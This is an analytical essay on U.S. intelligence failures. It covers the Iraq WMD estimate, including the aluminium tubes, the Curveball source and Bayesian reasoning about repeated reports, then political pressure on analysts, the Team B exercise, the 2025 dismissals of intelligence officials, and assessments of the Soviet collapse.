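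UN inspectors returned in November 2002 and found no banned weapons programmes. Many analysts attributed this to the inspectors' inexperience and Iraq's skill at deception. Laipson thinks analysts had underrated the inspectors for years. By the mid to late 1990s, she writes, the inspectors knew Iraq better than any government did and had begun to doubt that it still had stockpiles, but American analysts assumed that a UN body could not be as tough-minded as they were.

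Nobody inside the agencies tested the presumption. The drafters had a text ready for the other agencies by 23 September and held one all-day meeting on it on 25 September, and the heads of the agencies approved it on 1 October. The drafters skipped the usual review by outside experts. The Council's vice chairman later said that outsiders would only have been "an amen chorus", because nobody held a different view.

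He was nearly right, according to the political scientist Robert Jervis's *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010). No one, including opponents of the war and analysts in the Arab world, had offered an account of Saddam's behaviour close to the one that people now accept. In 1991 Saddam secretly ordered the destruction of his biological weapons to keep inspectors from finding them, and then kept hiding what remained of the programme. Only a handful of his advisers knew of some of these decisions. A government hiding its disarmament looks much like one hiding weapons, so analysts would have had to imagine a very odd policy. The agencies had red teams and devil's advocates for this purpose but did not use them.

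### The aluminium tubes

In March 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes made of a high-strength aluminium alloy, and they got samples from a shipment that never reached Iraq. Such tubes can serve as rotors in a gas centrifuge, which enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed. The CIA concluded that Iraq wanted them for centrifuges, and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which serves the Pentagon, agreed. The Energy Department, the government's main centre of nuclear expertise, thought Iraq more likely wanted them for its 81-millimetre artillery rockets. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed with Energy, as did the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the UN.

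Analysts could make progress on this question without a spy in Saddam's inner circle, because it was largely technical and, as *Case Study* points out, the critical facts were known or knowable. They could ask how well the tubes suited rockets and how well they suited centrifuges.

The tubes had the same dimensions and alloy as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. At least fourteen other countries had used the same alloy in rockets. Yet the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the designated experts on conventional weapons, judged the tubes highly unlikely to be rocket casings. Its two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the Iraqi rocket, which the Energy Department had circulated within the government in August 2001. The CIA then became more confident because the Army's experts had agreed with it.

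The CIA also turned down a chance to check whether the tubes were for rockets. Iraq had probably copied its rocket from an Italian model, the Medusa, and a CIA officer suggested getting the Medusa's exact specifications. In early September 2002 the agency rejected the request, saying it had already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges.

The second question was whether the tubes suited centrifuges. The Energy Department's laboratory at Oak Ridge found that they could enrich uranium, but poorly. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges to make one bomb a year, and a prototype it had built before the Gulf War was four to five times as productive. It was also trying to buy enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000 centrifuges, far more than any country seeking its first bomb had ever run. The CIA replied that Iraq would build what it could rather than the ideal design, and that older designs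 with aluminium rotors were the only ones it had managed without much foreign help. The argument was fair, and the commission accepted that this question was closer than the first.

Iraq had specified the tubes more precisely than rockets seemed to need, which looked suspicious, as even Energy's analysts acknowledged. But the precision did not fit centrifuges well either, because Iraq would have had to alter the tubes substantially before using them as rotors. Iraqis later told the Iraq Survey Group that their rockets had been inaccurate, and that engineers under pressure from a demanding boss had tightened the specifications in the hope of improving them, without working out the cause. The Group found that Iraq had accepted lower-quality tubes made in Iraq, which left some doubt about why it wanted such precise ones from abroad, but still concluded that rockets were the best explanation.

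The CIA and DIA interpreted ambiguous details in favour of centrifuges. In the estimate, analysts cited the price Iraq paid, up to $17.50 a tube, as a sign of the order's importance. An American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 for tubes without the tight tolerances. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a cover story. After that, almost nothing could count against the centrifuge theory, because silence from Iraq would also have looked like concealment.

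The CIA commissioned tests of the tubes' strength without inviting the Energy Department to take part. A CIA analyst told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, "We were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove". Pentagon rocket designers told Senate staff that the CIA's conclusions were "not correct at all", according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq ‘Failures’ Condemned*. McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, denied that the agency had pushed dissenting views aside and said that the estimate discussed the tubes "to a fault".

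McLaughlin was right that the dissents were in the text. The Energy and State departments both recorded their view that the tubes were probably for rockets. But the National Security Agency and the agency that analyses satellite images sided with the CIA, which made the majority look larger, although neither agency specialised in rockets or centrifuges. Tenet, the director of central intelligence, told the Senate committee that he had not known of the disagreement until the estimate was being drafted in September 2002, by which time analysts had been arguing about the tubes for well over a year.

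Only the State Department's bureau also rejected the larger claim that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Energy Department rejected the main evidence for this claim but still accepted the claim, relying on weaker signs such as Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and a report that it was seeking uranium from Niger. That report came from forged documents, one of which mentioned a meeting on Wednesday 7 July 2000, although that date was a Friday.

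### Curveball

The claim about mobile factories came mainly from an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball. He had sought asylum abroad, where a foreign intelligence service questioned him and passed its notes to the DIA. The DIA sent out almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. He described factories on vehicles, which made biological agents and could move to avoid inspectors. His story was plausible because inspectors had found Iraqi military documents that discussed mobile fermentation, and because his technical descriptions made sense to engineers.

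As the agencies absorbed his reports, they wrote about Iraq's biological weapons with growing certainty, although most of their evidence came from him. In December 2000 they cited "credible reporting from a single source" and said they could not confirm that Iraq had produced biological agents. By October 2001 CIA analysts judged that Iraq was still producing at least three agents. In September 2002 Tenet told senators, "we know Iraq has developed a redundant capability" to make them in mobile units.

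The DIA officers who distributed the reports did not try to check whether Curveball was honest. They saw their job as passing the reports on and left that question to analysts, who could judge only whether his account was consistent and technically possible. When the analysts called him "credible" in the estimate, they apparently meant that the designs he described would work, but most readers would have taken it to mean he was reliable.

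There were warnings from the start. The foreign service had said the Americans could not meet him, partly because he spoke no English. When an American did meet him in May 2000, to check him for signs of exposure to a biological agent, he spoke excellent English and appeared to have a hangover. In early 2001 the service reported that he was "out of control" and that it could not find him. In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that it believed much of what he said, but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. Satellite images also showed a wall across the route he said the vehicles took at one site, but analysts suggested it might be a temporary structure built to deceive them.

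The estimate cited multiple sources for its claim about the mobile factories. There were three besides Curveball, but each had supplied only one report. One source withdrew his story in October 2003. The DIA had declared another a fabricator in May 2002 but had not recalled his report, so analysts used it again in the estimate a few months later.

In the autumn of 2002 a CIA division chief asked the foreign service for access to Curveball. He says its representative told him over lunch that Curveball was "crazy" and might be making things up. In December one of the division's officers argued in a heated meeting that the agency should not rely on Curveball. A CIA weapons analyst defended Curveball's reports as detailed, accurate and corroborated, and her view prevailed. The division chief says he later warned McLaughlin in person, but McLaughlin does not remember the meeting. Nobody told Secretary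 of State Colin Powell about the doubts, and he used Curveball's claims in his speech to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. The CIA did not withdraw the reports until May 2004.

The commission reserved some of its strongest criticism for this episode. It accepted that spies sometimes deceive intelligence agencies. But here the agencies had reasons for doubt before the war, and they did not tell policymakers how much of the judgement about biological weapons rested on one unverified source.

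### What repeated reports are worth

A simple calculation shows how far repetition can mislead. Suppose an analyst thinks, from Iraq's past behaviour alone, that there is a 70 per cent chance it has mobile factories, or odds of 7 to 3. The analyst then receives five reports and judges each to be three times as likely if the factories exist as if they don't. Under Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability, each independent report multiplies the odds by three.

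| What the five reports are | Odds after reading them | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent sources | 7 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 to 3, or 567 to 1 | 99.8% |
| One useful source, repeated five times | 7 × 3 to 3, or 7 to 1 | 87.5% |
| One worthless source, repeated five times | 7 to 3 | 70% |

The numbers are made up, but Curveball's case is close to the last row. The analyst has the same number of reports in the first and last rows, but the chance of being wrong rises from 2 in 1,000 to 300 in 1,000. More reports from the same person can't show which row applies, so somebody has to check the source. Jervis writes that one reason the agencies were too certain about Iraq was that they overcounted their independent sources.

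The same rule applies to searches that find nothing. In a memorandum for a senior policymaker, the CIA wrote of the mobile factories that "years of fruitless searches by UNSCOM indicate they are well hidden" (UNSCOM was the UN inspection body). Suppose each search had a 20 per cent chance of finding the factories if they existed. A search is certain to fail if there are no factories and 80 per cent likely to fail if there are, so each failure multiplies the odds that they exist by 0.8. Ten independent failures would reduce the 70 per cent probability to about 20 per cent.

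The searches may not have been independent, because one good method of concealment could have defeated all of them. In that case, the probability that the factories existed should fall much less, but it should not rise, because a failed search can never be more likely if the factories exist than if they do not. At most, analysts could have argued that the searches were very weak evidence.

### Layering

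The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence also described a subtler way for analysts to become too certain, which it called layering. They build a new judgement mainly on earlier ones, with little new intelligence, and fail to carry the earlier uncertainty forward. The committee accepted that analysts often have to reason in steps, but it objected that readers could not see how uncertain the steps were.

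The clearest example in the 2002 estimate was its claim about chemical weapons. Analysts saw a particular type of tanker truck at suspected weapons sites and took it as a possible sign of chemical or biological activity. They inferred that Iraq might have been moving chemical weapons in the spring of 2002, then concluded from this that it had resumed production and might hold up to 500 tonnes of agent, much of it added in the past year. The trucks could have been there for decontamination, as *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004) explains, but they could also have been there in case of fire.

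If analysts had been 80 per cent sure of each of the three steps, given the one before, the chance that all three were right would have been 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent. A reader who saw only the last step would have put the chance at 80 per cent. The conclusion might still have been true for other reasons, but the trucks would have given it little support.

Analysts mentioned uncertainty in places, but mostly the possibility that they were underestimating Iraq's programmes. They warned that they were probably "seeing only a portion" of Iraq's efforts because Iraq was so good at hiding them. A policymaker would naturally conclude that the real programmes were larger than described. The analysts did not explain that the missing evidence might also mean the programmes were dormant.

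### Whether this was groupthink

The Senate committee blamed these errors on "group think". According to E-International Relations, William Whyte coined the term in 1952, and the psychologist Irving Janis developed it into a theory of foreign-policy disasters in 1972. Janis was describing small, close-knit groups whose members want agreement so much that they stop weighing alternatives realistically. He thought pressure to conform weakened a group's "reality testing", its ability to check its beliefs against the facts.

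The committee defined the term more loosely, as people making bad decisions because each tries to match what they think is the group's consensus. Among other symptoms, it said, those who worked on Iraq considered few alternatives, gathered information selectively, faced pressure to conform and explained away awkward facts together.

Some of these symptoms are well documented. The refusal to look up the Italian rocket is an example of selective information gathering. There is also some evidence of conformity. The Energy Department's analyst told the commission that his department had not wanted to say before the war that Iraq was *not* rebuilding its nuclear programme. A former senior intelligence officer said the department's position had "made sense politically but not substantively".

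Jervis objected that Janis's theory concerns small, cohesive groups, and the people who judged Iraq were not one. The record mostly supports him. Those people worked in many agencies, and they quarrelled. A former official compared one round of tests on the tubes to "throwing a lighted match into gasoline". The CIA also kept some of its doubts about Curveball from analysts elsewhere, which would be unlikely in a cohesive group. Foreign services believed in the weapons too, and pressure among American colleagues cannot explain that. Jervis (2017), in *The mother of all post-mortems*, notes that British and American intelligence made very similar errors.

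Janis's theory may fit some of the smaller teams better, such as the CIA analysts who worked on the tubes, but they might have behaved the same way because they were sure they were right. For the intelligence community as a whole, a shared assumption is the better explanation. Analysts in different agencies had the same memory of 1991, the same old information and, on biological weapons, largely the same source, so they could reach the same wrong answer without trying to please one another.

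Disagreement works well against groupthink but poorly against an assumption that all sides share. The agencies argued about the tubes for eighteen months, yet every agency except the State Department's bureau agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and even that bureau accepted that there might be a limited effort.

### Whether better work would have changed the answer

Both inquiries imply that sound methods would have brought the agencies much closer to the truth. Jervis accepts that the agencies made serious, correctable errors, but argues that correcting them would have made the agencies less certain without fundamentally changing their conclusion. He compares the evidence to a case strong enough to win a civil suit against Saddam, where the more probable account wins, but not to convict him in a criminal trial. He thinks that at several points the agencies' conclusions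 made more sense of the information than the truth did.

Jervis also warns against assuming that a wrong answer must come from bad reasoning. He doubts that investigators would have written the same reports if American troops had found the weapons, even though the analysts would have made the same mistakes. He thinks the Senate committee was the worst offender. In its defence, the committee had told its staff to set aside post-war discoveries as far as possible when reviewing the evidence.

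The commission's standard was close to Jervis's. It said the agencies should have been "less wrong" and more candid about what they did not know, but it did not expect them to conclude that Iraq had disarmed. It conceded that doubts would have remained even if they had recruited one of Saddam's confidants. Laurence Silberman, who co-chaired the commission, said the grave mistake was going from a judgement about Saddam's past behaviour to "90 percent certainty" that he had the weapons.

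But the commission went further than Jervis on the tubes, concluding that an even-handed assessment would have pointed to rockets. What analysts believed before the worst evidence reached them offers one test of the two views. On biological weapons, Jervis's claim holds up well. In 1999, before Curveball's first report, the agencies had already judged that Iraq was "probably continuing work" on such weapons. Without him they would presumably have kept that judgement, but with less confidence and without the claim about mobile factories. On nuclear weapons, by contrast, the agencies saw no major steps towards rebuilding the programme in December 2000, before the tubes. If they had identified the tubes correctly, they would have had little reason to change their view, so better work would probably have altered their conclusion as well as their confidence in it.

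Jervis could reply that analysts still could not have said that Saddam had given up. The State Department's bureau, which came closest to the truth, found insufficient evidence that he was rebuilding his nuclear programme, but it did not find that he wasn't. That distinction might not have mattered to a president who believed that Saddam would eventually get nuclear weapons, and Jervis doubts that more accurate intelligence in 2002 would have prevented the war. But Jay Rockefeller, the Senate committee's senior Democrat, said that Congress would not have authorised the war if the intelligence had been accurate.

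## Political influence on intelligence estimates

The inquiries into the Iraq estimate blamed poor analysis, but many critics accused the White House of politicization, which means shaping intelligence judgements to suit policy preferences. The White House was making a public case for war, and these critics believed it got the estimate it wanted.

Ignoring unwelcome intelligence is easier for leaders than changing it. No law obliges a president to read it, and Richard Nixon stopped reading his daily summary. In *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization*, the political scientist Joshua Rovner (2008) argues that leaders risk a scandal by trying to change estimates because they need allies in public arguments. When a president has committed to a policy that many people oppose, support from agencies with secret information is unusually persuasive, and their open disagreement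 is unusually damaging.

The British government had this motive in September 2002, when it was preparing a dossier on Iraq's weapons. In an essay for FPRI, an American foreign-policy institute, Rovner quotes Daniel Pruce of the prime minister's communications office. He suggested issuing the dossier in the name of the Joint Intelligence Committee, which writes Britain's main intelligence assessments, because that would make it "more interesting to the media".

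A cautious estimate does little to help win an argument. Rovner explains in SMU's *Joshua Rovner on Iraq and the Politics of Intelligence* that politicization leads analysts to express more confidence than patchy information can support. Politicization can therefore show in how certain an estimate sounds as well as in what it concludes.

### Pressure, signals and the agencies' own preferences

The crudest form of politicization is direct pressure, in which officials tell analysts what to conclude and promise rewards or threaten punishment. Comparing drafts could reveal it if the text changed after policymakers made a request and no new intelligence explained the change. Rovner found few clear examples. Leaders have good reason to leave no record, and they can say they were only testing the analysis, which is part of their job. They can also avoid arguing with analysts by appointing a like-minded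 director or setting up a separate unit. Rovner thinks the Pentagon probably created its Office of Special Plans for this purpose. The office looked for links between Saddam Hussein and terrorist groups before the Iraq war.

When analysts deny that they gave in to political pressure, the denial is weak evidence, because admitting it would mean confessing to a serious breach of professional duty. Suppose that nine in ten analysts who gave in would deny it, as would everyone who did not. By Bayes' rule, a denial then lowers the odds that an analyst gave in by only 10%.

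Leaders can also influence analysts indirectly. They may ask the same question repeatedly, or welcome one kind of answer and ignore another, until analysts learn which findings help their careers. In the 1980s some CIA analysts accused Robert Gates, who ran the agency's analysis, of doing this. He edited drafts closely and sent them back for revision, and they suspected that he would pass on only hawkish ones. Gates said he was demanding more rigour because the existing work was sloppy and unhelpful to policymakers. Settling the dispute would require comparing how he treated drafts of similar quality that reached opposite conclusions. Testimony from either side is a poor substitute, because analysts may soften or sharpen a sentence without noticing why, and those whose drafts are sent back may prefer to blame politics.

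The agencies can also slant estimates to suit their own preferences. *The Use and Abuse of Intelligence in the Public Square* (Warner, 2019) describes a well-documented case from the Vietnam War. Between 1965 and 1970 the CIA's economic analysts argued, despite growing evidence to the contrary, that North Vietnam was not sending arms through the Cambodian port of Sihanoukville. They conceded in 1970, when Cambodian officers who had overthrown the country's ruler showed the Americans proof of the shipments. Nixon suspected that the analysts had deliberately slanted their reports.

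A CIA historian later interviewed surviving participants. Some admitted that they had been convinced the military wanted to expand the war into Cambodia and had been determined not to give it an excuse. Their admission is more credible than a denial would have been, because it reflected badly on them. Even so, the historian concluded only that policy preferences had reinforced intellectual biases, not that they explained the whole error. Warner cautions that nobody knows how common such cases are.

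Presidents tend to suspect political influence on estimates more often than anyone can prove it. After a 2007 estimate played down Iran's nuclear weapons work, George W. Bush wondered whether analysts were trying so hard not to repeat their Iraq mistake that they had underestimated the threat. He wrote that he hoped they were not trying to influence policy. Rovner describes how such suspicions reinforce themselves. Leaders who fear sabotage look harder for the "right" answer, and analysts take this as an attempt to manipulate them.

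### The dispute over Iraq

The Robb-Silberman commission on Iraq made the main case in 2005 that intelligence had not been politicized. In *Case Study*, it reported that every analyst it questioned about Iraq's weapons denied changing a judgement because of political pressure. The CIA's ombudsman for politicization had reached the same finding in an inquiry that began in November 2003. A former head of the State Department's intelligence bureau, which dissented on Iraq's nuclear programme, said policymakers had never pressed for the "right" answer. The ombudsman thought the Iraq analysts had worked under more pressure than any others in the CIA's history, but he meant the volume and pace of the work. The commission added that officials are entitled to question analysts closely, even if they hope for different conclusions.

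The presidential order that created the commission did not authorise it to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence. The commission interviewed several of them, but only to learn how the agencies had reached and communicated their judgements. Its finding therefore concerns the analysts and does not clear officials of misrepresenting what analysts told them.

Some critics think the commission's own report contradicts its conclusion on politicization. Slate's *No Politics, Please—We're Spies* points to the Energy Department's support for the claim that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, which a former intelligence officer had said made sense only politically. Slate also objects that the commission counted only explicit demands as politicization, although the commission also applied a broader CIA definition, which covers officers who manipulate judgements to fit what they think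 policymakers want. But it checked for this mainly by asking the people who might have been implicated. The Energy Department's analysts said nobody had pressed them, directly or indirectly.

The commission did find that managers at the CIA's weapons centre rewarded judgements that fitted the consensus and discouraged others. After the war, one analyst there argued that Curveball, the main source on mobile weapons factories, had made up his story. His office director accused him of "making waves", and he later had to leave the centre. This happened too late to affect the 2002 estimate, but it suggests how managers treated dissent. The centre may not have been unusual. In an April 2004 survey, 17 per cent of its analysts said that some managers with strong views made it difficult to publish opposing ones, compared with 23 per cent across the CIA's analytic branch. Managers who enforce agreement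 on every subject would do so on Iraq even without pressure from the White House.

Paul Pillar, who coordinated the intelligence community's assessments of the Middle East from 2000 to 2005, thought the inquiries had asked the wrong question. In a talk that appears as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Intelligence, Policy, and the War in Iraq*, he said that they had in effect asked analysts whether anyone had pressured them and, not surprisingly, heard that nobody had. He believed the influence was subtler. Politically inspired questions could steer analysts towards topics that helped the case for war, and drafts that suited policy passed review more easily than others. Pillar said the commission had noticed this uneven treatment but never asked why managers behaved that way. He thought they wanted to avoid giving policymakers unwelcome papers.

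Pat Roberts, the Republican who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, replied that the committee had interviewed more than 250 analysts, including Pillar, and that none had reported pressure, according to the Washington Examiner's *(Update) “Politicized” Intelligence and the CIA* (2006). Roberts had a fair point about Pillar's silence, but the number of interviews adds little, because few of those analysts would have decided how the main judgements were worded. An opinion article in The Christian Science Monitor, *Politicizing intelligence?*, argued that Pillar had actually shown the agencies politicizing their own work. Pillar's evidence does put the managers at fault, but they could anticipate the administration's wishes only because officials had made them plain.

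Pillar and the commission disagreed less than it might seem. Pillar conceded that without politicization the judgements on weapons would probably have differed in wording, caveats and emphasis, but not fundamentally. The commission quotes the intelligence officer for the region, the post Pillar held, as describing a "zeitgeist" of official concern about Iraq's weapons. The officer also told the commission that he did not see how analysts could have reached another conclusion from the intelligence they had.

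The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) looked at the estimates instead of the testimony. Its researchers thought the agencies had a generally accurate picture of Iraq's nuclear and missile programmes until 2002, although they overestimated its chemical and biological weapons. The change in the October 2002 estimate, they wrote, "suggests, but does not prove" that policymakers' views had begun to influence the agencies unduly. They listed five signs of unusual pressure:

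- the vice president's repeated visits to CIA headquarters
- officials' demands to see raw intelligence
- the speed with which the agencies wrote the estimate
- the large number of dissents in it
- the separate intelligence operation that political appointees had set up in the Pentagon.

Two of these signs are weak. The Senate's deadline explains the speed, and the dissents show that agencies could still object. The other three show what officials wanted but not how analysts responded. Other events could also explain the change in the estimates. Since December 2000 the agencies had obtained the aluminium tubes and received most of Curveball's reports, and the September 11 attacks had taken place. Rovner thinks the pressure began in the summer of 2002, but the CIA was already telling senior officials in December 2001 that it believed the tubes were for centrifuges.

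Rovner's stronger example is the estimate of Iraq's chemical weapons. No earlier estimate had put the stockpile above 100 tonnes. The drafters based the new upper figure of 500 tonnes on the size of the stockpile before the 1991 Gulf War, not on new information. The tanker trucks could not have shown how many tonnes Iraq had.

The commission's own account also shows a direct link between the White House's public case and the wording of the estimate, although the commission did not call it politicization. The National Intelligence Council normally writes a classified estimate first and bases the public version on it. In May 2002, however, it accepted a White House assignment to write a public paper on Iraq's weapons when no such estimate existed. When the drafters later tried to make the two texts agree, they cut phrases such as "we assess" from the estimate's key judgements, which made the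 judgements sound more certain. Even if nobody asked for these cuts, they are the kind of change that Rovner and Pillar describe.

The administration also wanted evidence of a link between Iraq and al Qaeda, and Pillar said that its public use of raw reports gave the impression of an alliance. The agencies never judged the relationship to be anything close to one. Strong political interest did not change their view when the evidence was against an alliance. On weapons, by contrast, analysts already believed what officials wanted to hear, so pressure only had to make them sound more certain.

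Political pressure may also have discouraged the agencies from reconsidering their judgements. Tyler Drumheller, who headed the CIA's European division, spent months trying to follow up reports from Iraq's foreign minister, whom French intelligence had recruited. The minister said through intermediaries that Iraq had no mobile weapons factories. According to Rovner, headquarters refused to meet one of Drumheller's officers about the reports and told him that the issue was now "regime change", not intelligence, though this remark is second-hand. Political pressure may not be the only reason, since the agencies had made their judgements public by then and could not revise them without admitting a mistake.

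Politics probably made the estimate that Iraq had banned weapons more certain and the agencies slower to reconsider it, but it probably did not create the belief. Pillar's other complaint is more about leaders than analysts. The Carnegie Endowment (2006) quotes him as saying that no administration policymaker asked him for any assessment of Iraq until a year into the war. If so, officials may have wanted intelligence mainly to support a decision they had already made.

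### Team B

Leaders can also influence an estimate by choosing different people to write it. In August 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, proposed that President Ford authorise a rival analysis of Soviet nuclear forces. Its members thought the national estimates were understating Soviet progress. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, put the board off with the unanimous support of the heads of the intelligence agencies. His successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed to the rival analysis in 1976.

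The Senate Intelligence Committee's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) describes three outside groups, known together as Team B. Two studied technical questions and the third studied Soviet objectives. The advisory board had already decided that the estimates were too mild, and its members actively helped choose the groups.

Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the group on objectives. The CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) lists Paul Wolfowitz, later a senior Pentagon official, and several generals among the attendees. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprints the group's mandate, which was to determine "whether a good case could be made" that Soviet objectives were more ambitious than the estimates suggested, but not whether one could be made that they were less ambitious.

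Pipes's group concluded that the Soviet Union intended to overtake the United States in nuclear weapons and was building forces to fight and win a nuclear war. It argued that the agencies had misread Soviet behaviour by assuming that Soviet leaders shared the American idea of deterrence, in which neither side can win such a war. Its conclusions leaked to the press in December 1976.

The Senate committee approved of outside review and thought Team B's two technical groups had been useful, but it found that the choice of members for the objectives group had "predetermined" the outcome. The agencies made matters worse by sending fairly junior specialists to debate well-known and articulate opponents. Senator Gary Hart, a Democrat, went further, calling the exercise camouflage for a political effort to force a bleaker estimate. The committee rejected a press claim that Team B had turned the official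 estimate around "180 degrees", so Team B's direct effect on the text was smaller than its reputation suggests.

Two senators defended Team B. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a Democrat, argued that the point of the exercise was to challenge the official view, so it made sense to choose people who disagreed with it. Malcolm Wallop, a Republican, objected that the committee had judged the quality of the two sides without asking which was right. He said the estimates had wrongly predicted first that the Soviet Union would not try to match the number of American missiles, and then that it would not greatly exceed it.

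Wallop was right that accuracy matters, and later evidence counts against Team B's own forecasts. Team B thought the Soviet Union might have built about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984. According to the historian Anne Hessing Cahn, it had built 235. Team B also found no sign that the Soviet Union had a new way of detecting American submarines without using sound, yet suggested that it might already have deployed one. Analysts later made the same mistake about Iraq when they treated failed searches for weapons as evidence that the weapons were well hidden.

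Team B's opinions nonetheless gained ground. By 1978 Moynihan thought they had gone from heresy to respectability. Ten years after the exercise, Pipes's *Team B* presented it as part of American strategists' turn away from mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that each side deters the other by being able to destroy it. His account concerns the group's influence and does not show that it was right about Soviet forces.

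The advisory board had a legitimate reason to seek a second opinion, since the agencies had made real mistakes. But it chose both the question and the people who would answer it, which made one answer much more likely. Investigators can identify this kind of influence without confessions from analysts, because the mandate and the list of members are on record.

### Two dismissals in 2025

The two best-known recent disputes followed assessments that contradicted President Trump. In March 2025 he invoked the Alien Enemies Act, a 1798 wartime law, to deport alleged members of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. He claimed in his proclamation that the gang was acting at the direction of Venezuela's government. In a memorandum of 7 April, the National Intelligence Council judged that the government probably had no policy of cooperating with the gang and was not directing its operations in the United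 States. The FBI partly disagreed, believing that some Venezuelan officials had helped gang members migrate.

The memorandum became public in early May after a freedom-of-information request. About a week later Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, dismissed the Council's acting chair, Michael Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Her office said she was working to end the "weaponization and politicization" of the intelligence community, and officials accused the two of political bias against Trump. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said that without evidence to justify the dismissals, analysts could only conclude that their jobs depended on agreeing with the president.

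Gabbard's office published no evidence that the two officials had slanted the memorandum, which records the FBI's disagreement. The New York Times did report on emails showing pressure in the other direction, in which Joe Kent, Gabbard's acting chief of staff, asked for the memorandum to be rewritten so that nobody could use it against her or the president. Investigators of the Iraq estimate found nothing so explicit. But officials may properly ask analysts to reconsider a judgement, and the Council kept its main conclusion, which was not the one the administration wanted. The emails also do not prove why Gabbard dismissed the two officials.

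In June 2025 American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites, and Trump said they had "obliterated" them. Within days a preliminary assessment leaked to the press, in which Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) analysts judged that the attack had set back Iran's nuclear programme by only a few months. The White House called the assessment wrong, and officials stressed that the analysts had low confidence in it. The CIA's director said that Iran would need years to rebuild the damaged facilities.

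On 22 August Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the DIA's director, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse. Officials cited a loss of confidence and gave no details. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, accused the administration of treating intelligence as a loyalty test.

The evidence that the estimate led to the removal is weaker here than in the Venezuelan case. Two months passed between the leak and the removal, and no published document connects them. Hegseth also removed two senior naval officers that day who had no known part in the assessment. He might have removed Kruse over the leak, which would be a legitimate complaint, or over something unrelated. But a "loss of confidence" without details is compatible with any motive, including the one critics allege.

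A dismissal can affect later estimates whatever the leader's motive. Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, argues that a campaign of firings and withdrawn security clearances is teaching intelligence officers that only silence will protect their jobs. This would be an indirect signal in Rovner's sense, and it would influence analysts even if officials never asked for a particular conclusion. Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence* (2026) discusses a survey in which CIA analysts expressed concern that political influence was compromising objectivity. Such a survey can show that analysts feel pressure, but only comparing drafts and evidence could show whether they have changed their estimates. Congress is one of the few outside bodies with the access to make that comparison, but Banco and Landay report that the agencies have been slower to share intelligence with it during Trump's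 second term and have at times stopped.

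## Foreseeing a sudden break: the Soviet collapse

The Soviet Union, a federation of fifteen republics that the Communist Party ruled from Moscow, broke up in December 1991. American intelligence agencies had watched it for more than forty years and studied it more closely than any other country. Yet many people, including former officials who received the agencies' reports, believe that the CIA did not see the breakup coming. That would be a different kind of failure from the Iraq estimate, in which analysts were too sure of something false.

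Mikhail Gorbachev became leader of the Soviet Communist Party in March 1985, when the economy was stagnating. He tried to reform it and allowed much freer speech, a policy he called glasnost. In 1989 the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell, and several Soviet republics were pressing for independence. In August 1991, days before Gorbachev was to sign a treaty giving the republics more authority, a group of senior officials tried to seize power and failed. On 8 December Boris Yeltsin, Russia's elected president, agreed with the leaders of Ukraine and Belarus to dissolve the union, and Gorbachev resigned on 25 December.

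### What analysts foresaw, and when

People who say the CIA "missed" the collapse can mean that it overlooked the failing economy, the political crisis of the late 1980s, the danger to Gorbachev or the end of the state itself. The record differs for each, and also between the CIA's own analysts and the National Intelligence Estimates, which all the agencies had to agree on. The table relies on declassified documents, many of which appear in the CIA's *At Cold War's End*.

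| Judgement | CIA analysts | National estimates | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic stagnation | Reported from 1977 | Stated plainly in 1985 | Growth kept slowing |
| Political crisis | April 1989: least stable since the 1930s | November 1989: turmoil manageable for two years. November 1990: old order in its "death throes" | Strikes, ethnic conflict and secession by 1990 |
| Threat to Gorbachev | September 1989: long-term chances "doubtful at best". April 1991: hardliners preparing to use force | November 1989: position "relatively secure" | Coup attempt in August 1991 |
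| Dissolution | May 1991: power will shift to the republics within a year unless a coup prevents it | September 1991: disintegration the least likely of three outcomes | December 1991 |

The CIA reported the Soviet economic slowdown early and in public. In June 1977 Stansfield Turner, then director of central intelligence, told a congressional committee that the Soviet Union could not keep making up for its inefficiency by adding more labour and capital. In 1979 he called a further decline in growth "inevitable" through most of the 1980s. A year later he suggested that by the mid-1980s things might look dismal enough to push Soviet leaders into structural reform, which is roughly what happened. MacEachin's *CIA Assessments of the Soviet Union* reprints these passages with excerpts from some thirty other CIA documents.

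Analysts were slower to conclude that economic trouble could endanger the regime. In 1982 they expected the police to keep dissent under control, helped by the people's "traditional passivity toward deprivation". In the National Intelligence Estimate of November 1985, the agencies described many social and economic problems but judged that these would not threaten Kremlin rule over the next five years or "for the foreseeable future". Berkowitz (2008), in *U.S. Intelligence Estimates of the Soviet Collapse*, points out that the collapse came just after the five-year period ended. This excuses the five-year forecast but not the words "foreseeable future". The drafters did acknowledge that tensions might threaten the regime at some "unforeseeable future time", but this was too vague for policymakers to plan for.

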